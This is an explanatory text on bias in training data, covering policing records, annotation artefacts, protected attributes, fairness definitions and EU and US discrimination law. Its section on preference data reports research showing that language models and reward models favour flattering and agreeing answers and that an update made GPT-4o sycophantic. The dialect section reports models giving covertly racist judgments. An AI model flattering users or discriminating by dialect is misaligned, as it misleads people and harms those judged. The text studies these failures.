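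Some researchers restrict the label to arrests for violent crime, hoping that police pursue these crimes more evenly. Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race. The size and even the direction of the gap depended on other characteristics of the crime, so a single correction for each race can't fix the label.

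Checking a tool against the same kind of records it learned from can give false reassurance. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that developers often call rearrest tools objective because two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same score. But those two people may have committed different numbers of crimes. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach point out that other tools may agree with COMPAS only because they also learned from arrests.

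Police decisions can also affect the next round of data. If a program sends officers to the district with more recorded drug crime, they will find more drug crime there, and the new records will reinforce the program's prediction. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac for Oakland, California, in which such a program kept sending police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. The original records may also come from unlawful policing. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that used or developed predictive tools while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

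### Emergency calls in Delhi

Delhi's predictive policing system relies on a different kind of record. According to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, the Delhi Police and an institute of the Indian space agency began developing it in 2015, with data from the emergency telephone number and a national police database. *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020), by Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, examines how these data come about. In Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda*, Marda says they first hoped to examine datasets and models, but realised they had to start with how people create the data.

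Call-takers decide what type of crime each caller is reporting. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan describes call-takers who said that only poor areas use the number, that people there are always fighting, and that many harassment complaints are really about teaching a man a lesson. The location database also works badly for temporary settlements, which lack standard addresses. A dot on the crime map therefore means that somebody called, a call-taker believed and classified the report, and the database found a location.

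These errors could bias the data in opposite directions. Marda says that call-takers take calls from poorer people less seriously, which would make crime in poor areas look rarer than it is. Heavier use of the emergency number in those areas would make crime there look more common. Marda and Narayan conclude that the data overrepresent the poor. Their interviews and observations are good evidence of how errors arise, but measuring the net effect would require an independent source, such as a survey of crime victims.

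Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, built a simulation from a crime victimization survey in Bogotá. Because victims report crime more often in some districts than in others, the predicted hotspots shifted from some high-crime districts to districts with higher reporting rates. Using victim reports instead of arrest data therefore avoids the errors in arrest records but not those caused by uneven reporting. Choudhary (2026) describes a newer hotspot model, evaluated with the Delhi police, that combines historical data with experts' input. If the experts share the call-takers' preconceptions, their input could add to the bias.

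Better labels would not prevent people from misreading the results. When Narayan pointed out that recent maps showed no crime in supposedly crime-prone Muslim areas, a policeman replied that the residents went to richer areas to steal.

### Annotation artefacts

When people write the training examples themselves, their writing habits can reveal the labels. To create SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the work on competency problems, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The researchers assumed that each label described only the relation between the caption and the worker's sentence, but it also recorded which instruction the worker was following.

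Workers developed shortcuts when writing sentences for the dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that false sentences often contained words such as "nobody" and "never". True sentences tended to use general terms, such as "animal" for a dog, and sentences that might be true often added details, such as a purpose or an adjective.

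They tested how well these habits predicted the label by training a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. Without the caption, nobody can know whether "A man is asleep" is true of the photo, so a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label. It got about 67% right on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% on the more varied MultiNLI, where that guess gets 35%. In a partial-input test like this one, the builder withholds something essential to the task and checks whether a model can still predict the label.

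In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used ten datasets to test a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. On six of them, the model was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and it reached 69% accuracy on SNLI.

These artefacts also inflated the scores of models that received both sentences. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test examples that their one-sentence classifier got wrong, the accuracy of the best of three such models on SNLI fell from about 87% to about 73%. In some of the remaining examples, the usual clues point to the wrong answer, so 73% does not estimate how accurate the model would be without artefacts.

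A high score on a partial-input test proves that a clue exists, but not that a model with the full input depends on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the first sentences of 600 examples and found that a later model trained on such data could still respond to the changes. A low score does not prove that a dataset has no artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that some artefacts appear only when a model is given both parts of the input. For example, if false sentences shared fewer words with their captions than true ones did, a model could use this overlap, but a test using only one sentence would not detect it.

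### Length and agreement in preference data

Developers of language models commonly show raters two answers to the same request and record which one the raters prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method treats the preferred answer as the better one, but a rater in a hurry may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly formatted, or because it matches their views.

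In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of answers in which one exaggerated a feature. Reward models and other models that judge answers chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. In a set of training data, the features had a slight negative correlation with human choices on average (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's scores (0.36). Raters' tastes therefore can't explain all of the bias, some of which must arise in the reward models.

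There is better evidence that people themselves prefer agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated the flattering answers higher in quality.

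OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the usual method, the reward model assigns the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of each answer by

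exp(reward / λ)

where λ sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.2 and the model originally agreed half the time, the odds of agreement become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so it now agrees 88% of the time. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result: as training begins, agreement increases whenever agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

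Replacing human raters with a language model leaves open the question of what the label means. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such automated judges. A judge's agreement with human raters, often cited as a reason to trust it, is weak evidence of quality if the raters also reward length or flattery.

### Writing down what a label means

Builders could have stated the assumptions behind most of these labels in a sentence before training anything, though doing so takes some practice. In the class that Black and colleagues studied, a team working on organ transplants could not agree on its task. Some members said it was to decide who should receive a transplant, and others said it was to predict who would receive one at a particular hospital. Hospital records provide labels only for the second task.

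A builder can write a short entry for each label, and for any important feature, as follows:

1. State what the decision-maker needs to know, without using the name of any column in the data.
2. Describe how the record comes into being: who creates it, what instructions they follow and what has already happened to the person or thing it describes.
3. List the ways in which the record could differ from what the decision-maker needs to know, including events that nobody records, treatment that changes the outcome, default values and the habits of writers or raters.
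4. For each error, say which people it affects most and in which direction.
5. Find a measurement produced in a different way, and compare groups that have the same value of the label.

The transplant team needs to know who would benefit most from an organ. The record shows who received one, which depends on referral, travel and a matching donor as well as on medical benefit. It probably understates the benefit for patients who live far from a transplant centre. The team could check this by comparing how ill nearby and distant patients were when the model gave them the same score.

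When no second measurement exists, the builder can still name the model's output after the record it predicts. A judge who reads "probability of rearrest" instead of "risk of reoffending" has more reason to ask about policing.

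## Protected attributes: excluding correlations that may be accurate

A lender could include every past borrower in its data, record every repayment correctly and still find that race or sex helps predict who will repay. Better sampling and labels can correct sampling artefacts and label bias, but better data would only make this correlation more certain. Any reason for the lender to ignore it has to come from ethics or law.

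Real cases often involve more than one of these problems. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school that received too many applications in the 1980s. An employee wrote a program to reproduce the selectors' past decisions, and to match them he gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. The weights accurately reflected the selectors' decisions, but they were not evidence of who would make a good doctor, so a better label might have removed them. Deciding whether to exclude a correlation is harder when the label is sound.

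### The arguments for and against exclusion

Suppose 5% of borrowers in group A default on a one-year loan and 10% in group B, the groups are the same size, and the lender loses the whole loan each time. To break even at a default rate of p, it must charge interest of

p / (1 − p)

which is 5.3% for group A and 11.1% for group B. A lender that ignores the groups would charge everyone 8.1%.

Nine in ten borrowers in group B repay, but if the lender uses group membership, those who repay are charged twice as much interest as group A because of other people's defaults. Some argue for excluding group membership because using it fails to treat these borrowers as individuals. But all prediction works this way, and reliable borrowers with low incomes also pay for the defaults of others with low incomes, so the argument needs a reason to treat race differently from income. Friedler, Scheidegger and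 Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, cite an answer from the economist John Roemer that people should not lose out because of the circumstances of their birth but can be held accountable for their effort and choices. This principle applies well to race, but it doesn't cleanly separate race from income, which also depends partly on birth.

A second argument is that accurate data can record past injustice. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a prejudiced employer who turns down a qualified applicant. Without a job, the applicant is more likely to default on a loan. The higher risk is real, but a lender that uses race to predict it penalizes people for the employer's prejudice. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) warns that some of the useful patterns programs find are just existing patterns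 of exclusion and inequality.

Using such patterns can also make an existing disadvantage worse. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, and someone who can't borrow to buy a car may be unable to take a better job. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer that selects for punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often. Selecting for punctuality would then put them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better in other ways.

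The main argument against exclusion is that less accurate predictions harm people. In the example, borrowers in group A pay 8.1% instead of 5.3%, and some of them are poor too. A competitor that still uses the groups can offer group A a lower rate, leaving the first lender with mostly group B borrowers, who default more often than it assumed when setting its rate. Exclusion may also cause a model to misjudge the people it was supposed to protect. In the United States, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Exclusion is easier to defend when each person affected loses a little, as with the loans, than when it leads to a longer prison sentence or a missed diagnosis.

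### Whether recorded differences are real

Some of this disagreement is about qualities such as ability, which nobody can observe directly. A builder needs an assumption to infer these qualities from records such as test scores, and Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", the records measure the qualities accurately. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same qualities, so any difference between their records comes from something else.

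Suppose a university admits applicants who score at least 600 on a test, and group B scores 40 points lower on average than group A. If the scores accurately reflect applicants' ability, the university should use them as they are. If the two groups have the same average ability, it should add 40 points to each score in group B.

| | The gap is a flaw in the test | The gap is real |
|---|---|---|
| University uses the scores as they are | Rejects someone in group B who scored 570 but has an ability of 610 | Makes no systematic error |
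| University adds 40 points for group B | Makes no systematic error | Admits someone in group B with an ability of 570 and rejects someone in group A with 595 |

Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of this. If the records are accurate, a rule that gives similar treatment to people with similar records also gives similar treatment to people with similar abilities. (A yes-or-no decision can't fully achieve this, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.) If the groups are equal, giving them the same outcomes avoids discrimination between them. Neither guarantee holds under the other assumption.

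The two assumptions are extremes, and a gap can be partly real. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance test, work differently for African American students. The research is a reason to distrust some of the score gap, but it doesn't show that the whole gap is an error.

"We're all equal" can also mean that the gap is real but the university chooses to disregard it because it comes from, say, worse neighbourhood schools. No test of ability could refute this view, because it concerns what the university owes its applicants. A university that wants students who are ready now could reasonably treat the same scores differently from one that wants students with high potential at birth.

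*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same choice to arrest records, because a builder usually can't measure whether two groups really reoffend equally often. Barocas and colleagues report that some researchers would assume real abilities are far more equal than the data suggest. A builder who makes either assumption should record it in the label's written entry.

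### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting the race or sex column may not exclude that information, because other features often carry it too. This redundant encoding can reveal a person's group even when each feature reveals very little alone. Suppose a population splits evenly into two groups, and several independent features each match a person's group 70% of the time. A majority vote of five such features identifies the group 84% of the time, and a vote of fifteen does so 95% of the time.

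Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group that nobody would recognise as a proxy for skin colour: people born between 1981 and 1987 who drive a certain model of car and live in a certain postcode, 90% of whom have dark skin. A company could use such a group to hide deliberate discrimination, or could discriminate through it unknowingly. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that whenever membership of a protected group predicts a company's neutral goal, the company may adopt a proxy for membership without knowing why it works.

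Inspecting individual decisions can also miss proxies. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, studied a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. An explanation for one man's favourable decision listed his age, savings, loan length, marital status and reason for borrowing. It did not mention sex, but within that dataset it could apply only to men.

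Deleting a protected attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that knows a driver's race can adjust for this preference and isolate the part that indicates aggression. Without data on race, the insurer can use only the colour of the car, so it overcharges careful drivers of that race. Barocas and colleagues also note that most methods for making models fairer require data on who belongs to which group.

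The strength of redundant encoding varies. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that additional data from electronic health records revealed little more about patients' race and ethnicity, and their estimates of race stayed noisy. A builder therefore has to measure how much the remaining features reveal about a protected attribute.

### Race in medical images

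Medical images are an extreme case, because doctors had generally assumed that X-rays don't show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans in the main external tests and 0.81 for mammograms.

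Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks identified race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The networks still performed well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, which left images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. They concluded that removing racial information from images may be impossible.

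The earlier study shows that networks can learn to recognise race, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease does so. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and tested how well a small classifier could predict race from the network's internal features. The classifier's AUC was only 0.639. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier results, which used different racial groups and test images, but it suggests that a diagnostic network retains much less about race than a network can learn when trained to predict it. At an outside hospital, cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic accuracy. At the original hospital, cropping made no difference to the AUC for race.

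The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, apparently from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and these predictions did not transfer well.

To test whether a network uses an attribute, researchers often erase the attribute from its internal features and check whether diagnosis becomes less accurate. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, points out that a drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. The network may be using age to guess who is ill, or a disease may change an image in the same way as ageing, so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease. To distinguish between the two, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person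 of similar age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. Age and sex are then almost useless for predicting who is ill, so any remaining drop must come from erasing image changes that the disease shares with ageing or sex differences.

Sharma tested six models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered AUC in all 12 tests, by up to 0.090 on a set of retinal photographs in which the healthy people were younger than the glaucoma patients. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can detect. The models had therefore used age and sex as predictors. Sharma calls this a fairness problem because healthy older people would get more false alarms. But glaucoma is more common in older people, so using age could improve accuracy in a population with the same age pattern. Whether to exclude age depends on how harmful those false alarms would be.

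### Separating acceptable from unacceptable paths

A builder may want to remove some effects of a protected attribute and keep others. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable if we accept its influence as non-discriminatory, even though sex affects it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along a causal path that no resolving variable blocks.

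They also define the opposite case, a proxy, as something the attribute affects that should not influence the decision. (This is narrower than the usual sense of any feature that carries information about the attribute.) A prediction R avoids proxy discrimination based on P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′,

where "do" means setting the proxy to a value by intervention instead of observing it.

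Counterfactual fairness applies counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute. It removes every effect of the attribute on the prediction, so each person's prediction must be the same as if they had belonged to another group. To check this, the builder infers the person's background factors, which the attribute does not affect, then changes the attribute and works out what else would change.

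A lending example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose past segregation affects where people live, and credit scores follow this invented equation:

score = 650 − 20B − 30D + U

B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. D is 1 for people who live in a district with few banks, and U stands for everything else. Ana and Ben both live in the district and both have a U of 20. Ana belongs to group B and lives there only because of segregation. Ben belongs to group A and would live there whatever his group. Ana's score is 620 and Ben's is 640, both below the 660 the lender requires.

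| What the lender decides | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The credit score is a resolving variable | 620, declined | 640, declined |
| The district is a proxy, so add back its 30 points | 650, declined | 670, approved |
| Use the score each person would have had in group A | 670, approved | 640, declined |

The first rule accepts anything that reaches the decision through the credit score. The second cancels the effect of the district for everyone but doesn't restore the 20 points Ana loses for other reasons connected with her group. The third satisfies counterfactual fairness. It restores everything Ana lost because of her group but does nothing for Ben, whose address doesn't depend on his group. The lender has to decide whether it objects to using the district at all or only to the effects of group membership. The graph doesn't settle that choice, and the law may restrict it.

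Applying the third rule also requires knowing where Ana would have lived, which nobody can observe. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations used to infer this, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a test using only the data can't always detect unresolved discrimination, because different causal graphs can fit the same data.

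Kusner and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with data on 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 with race and sex included and 0.894 without them. Two counterfactually fair models, built on different causal assumptions, had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% higher than the model that included race and sex. Some of this loss may not be real, because Kusner and colleagues believe race and sex also bias the first-year grades they used to measure it.

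A counterfactually fair prediction, like other counterfactually invariant predictions, has a demographic parity gap of zero if the background factors it uses are independent of the attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal approval rates alone don't guarantee counterfactual fairness because, as with the film genres, individual predictions can change while the totals still match.

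### Whether race or sex can vary alone

Critics object that nobody can change a person's race or sex and keep everything else fixed. A person born into another racial group would probably have had different parents and perhaps a different school and neighbourhood, and other people would certainly have treated them differently. It is unclear in what sense this would be the same applicant. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours.

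In Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, changing a protected attribute holds constant only what that attribute does not affect. Part of the objection rests on a misreading of this definition. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for instance, describes counterfactual fairness as changing race or sex while all other attributes remain constant. If Ana's district and credit score stayed fixed when her group changed, any model that did not use the group directly would pass the test.

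In reply to the rest of the objection, Kusner and colleagues argue that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. For example, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. Kilbertus and colleagues, more cautiously, accept that interventions on race or sex are hard even to conceive, and recommend intervening instead on proxies such as names or languages spoken at home.

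These replies work well when an employer reacts to a name, but less well for effects that build up over a lifetime, such as Ana's address, because the answer then depends on a causal model that nobody can fully test. A lender could still use such a model to make its assumptions explicit, but should not present the adjusted score as a measurement.

### Sex and race in kidney tests

Doctors openly use some protected attributes. They diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men, because healthy women have less haemoglobin on average. A single threshold would lead them to diagnose many healthy women with anaemia or miss it in men.

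Equations for estimating kidney function once used both sex and race. They estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Men have more muscle on average, so the equations adjust for sex. The standard 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level. If a white patient's result was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the white patient would qualify.

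In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation that leaves out race but keeps sex. Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed it, found that the old equation had overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by about as much in Black participants (3.6) and overestimated it by more than before in others (3.9). An equation that also used cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, was more accurate, and its errors differed less between the groups. In 2023, the US transplant network began restoring waiting time that Black patients had lost under the old equations.

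The case for using sex is stronger than the case for using race because the link between sex and muscle is well understood. Race is a social category that was used as a proxy for a biological difference nobody had established, and the adjustment delayed care for a group that already had worse access to it. The cystatin C result also suggests that measuring the relevant quantity more directly can resolve some of these dilemmas, because the attribute then adds less information.

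### Names and dialect in language models

A language model that receives no field for race may still respond to names or ways of writing associated with race. An early example is a 2013 finding, described by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, that Google searches for names common among African Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for names common among white people. Google's system had probably learned this from which advertisements people clicked.

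In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models, including GPT-4, on texts in African American English (another name for African American Language) and standard American English. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. In a second experiment, where the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

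These models are now old and the trials were artificial, but the problem also appeared in later models and in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with negative traits. Stating that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing the models text in the dialect, so safety training had not reliably suppressed the explicit bias either.

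Tests with names gave different results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked leading models of mid-2025 to choose applicants for interviews. An instruction to avoid bias worked with simple prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a company description and a limit on how many applicants to accept, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. The models also inferred race or sex from cues such as the college an applicant had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points by removing directions associated with race and sex from the models' internal features.

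A builder therefore can't assume which group a model will favour, or rely on the model's explanation to find out. Changing names on otherwise identical applications is a good test because the tester doesn't have to imagine how the applicant's life would have differed in another group. But because the rest of the application stays the same, the test can't detect disadvantage that affects the decision through it, such as an employment gap caused by an earlier employer's discrimination.

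## What discrimination and AI law require of training data

Whether an employer or lender may keep using a proxy it finds in its model is partly a legal question. Discrimination law governs decisions about people, not correlations as such, so the answer depends on what the model is for, the reason for using the feature, and which courts would hear a complaint. The EU's AI Act adds some duties that apply directly to datasets.

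### Intent and effects

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar definitions for sex and, in employment, for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

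US law calls intentional discrimination disparate treatment. A lender that uses postcodes because it wants fewer Black borrowers commits it even if race appears nowhere in its data. Disparate impact requires no intent. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, recounts that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and that both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. In 1991, Congress wrote a disparate-impact test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on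 employment discrimination.

### A postcode under both systems

Suppose a warehouse trains a model on its staff records to predict which applicants will stay for a year. Staff who live nearby have tended to stay longer, so the model shortlists applicants from nearby postcodes. The warehouse could instead shortlist applicants who say they can reach the site in time for the early shift. Suppose both rules shortlist 180 of 400 applicants, and the people they select stay equally long.

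| Rule | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a nearby postcode | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.5 |
| Can reach the early shift | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.8 |

An EU court would first ask why the warehouse uses postcodes. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters about six metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mostly Roma district. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Direct racial discrimination can almost never be justified.

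If the warehouse had no such reason, the court would consider indirect discrimination. Halving a group's chance of being shortlisted is a clear disadvantage. Once an applicant has shown enough for the court to presume discrimination, the warehouse has to justify its rule. Keeping staff longer is a legitimate aim, and postcodes help to achieve it. But the question about the early shift works equally well and does less harm to group B, so using postcodes isn't necessary and the warehouse would probably lose.

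A US court applying Title VII would also treat a deliberate proxy as intentional discrimination, and business necessity is no defence to that. Without intent, a claim has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. US agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of one. The postcode rule falls below that line, at 0.5, and the early-shift rule just meets it.
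2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The warehouse would probably lose here too if it refused to switch. The two systems differ more when the alternative is slightly worse. If staff chosen by the early-shift rule left a little sooner, a US applicant would struggle at the third step, but an EU court could still find that the harm to group B was out of proportion to the benefit.

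Machine learning makes the second step easier for employers. Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that a model could often pass simply because it predicts something about the job, which is what it is trained to do. That defence is weaker if the label is biased, for example because managers unfairly dismissed workers from group B.

### The duty to examine datasets for bias

A discrimination claim usually comes after someone has lost a job or a loan, but the AI Act requires some checks earlier. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include most software for selecting job applicants or scoring credit, and some systems in policing, education and public services.

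Article 10(2)(f) of the EU AI Act requires a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Article 10(2)(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

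Article 10 doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify which measure to use, such as the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap. It also doesn't require a provider to remove every correlation with a protected attribute. To decide whether using postcodes could lead to prohibited discrimination, the provider has to consider the same questions of aim and necessity as a court.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed above, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. A system lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.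 Whether retraining on new data counts as such a change will matter a great deal for models that companies update often.

### Sensitive data as a tool for finding bias

Checking a dataset for ethnic bias usually requires knowing people's ethnicity, but EU data-protection law generally prohibits using that information. The prohibition covers "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health, sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can test for sex or age bias under the ordinary data-protection rules.

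The same regulation added Article 4a to the AI Act, creating an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. An earlier version covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use such systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

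1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the sensitive data, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect them.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
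6. Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

To meet the first condition, the warehouse could start by comparing its favoured postcodes with published census figures on ethnicity. If that comparison answered the question, the exception would not apply. But district averages can't show whether the model treats two ethnic groups differently within one district, so checking for that might justify collecting individual data. The fourth condition, read literally, makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Because of the fifth, a company that wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect the data again.

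Article 4a extends the exception beyond providers of high-risk systems but states that this extension creates no obligation to look for bias. A bank that uses someone else's credit model may therefore test it with sensitive data, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. Choosing not to test is no defence to a discrimination claim, because indirect discrimination doesn't depend on whether the bank knew about the effect.

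In a joint opinion on the draft on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of correcting bias but worried that companies could abuse an exception covering every AI system. They asked lawmakers to keep the standard of strict necessity and to limit the extension to cases where bias could do serious harm. They were also concerned about delaying the high-risk rules. The final text requires strict necessity throughout. Outside high-risk systems, it limits the exception to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to prohibited discrimination, still a broad range.

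### The US retreat from effects-based liability

While the EU was making it easier to look for unequal effects, the US government was abandoning enforcement against them. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026), the order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include such liability, though an executive order can't repeal a statute.

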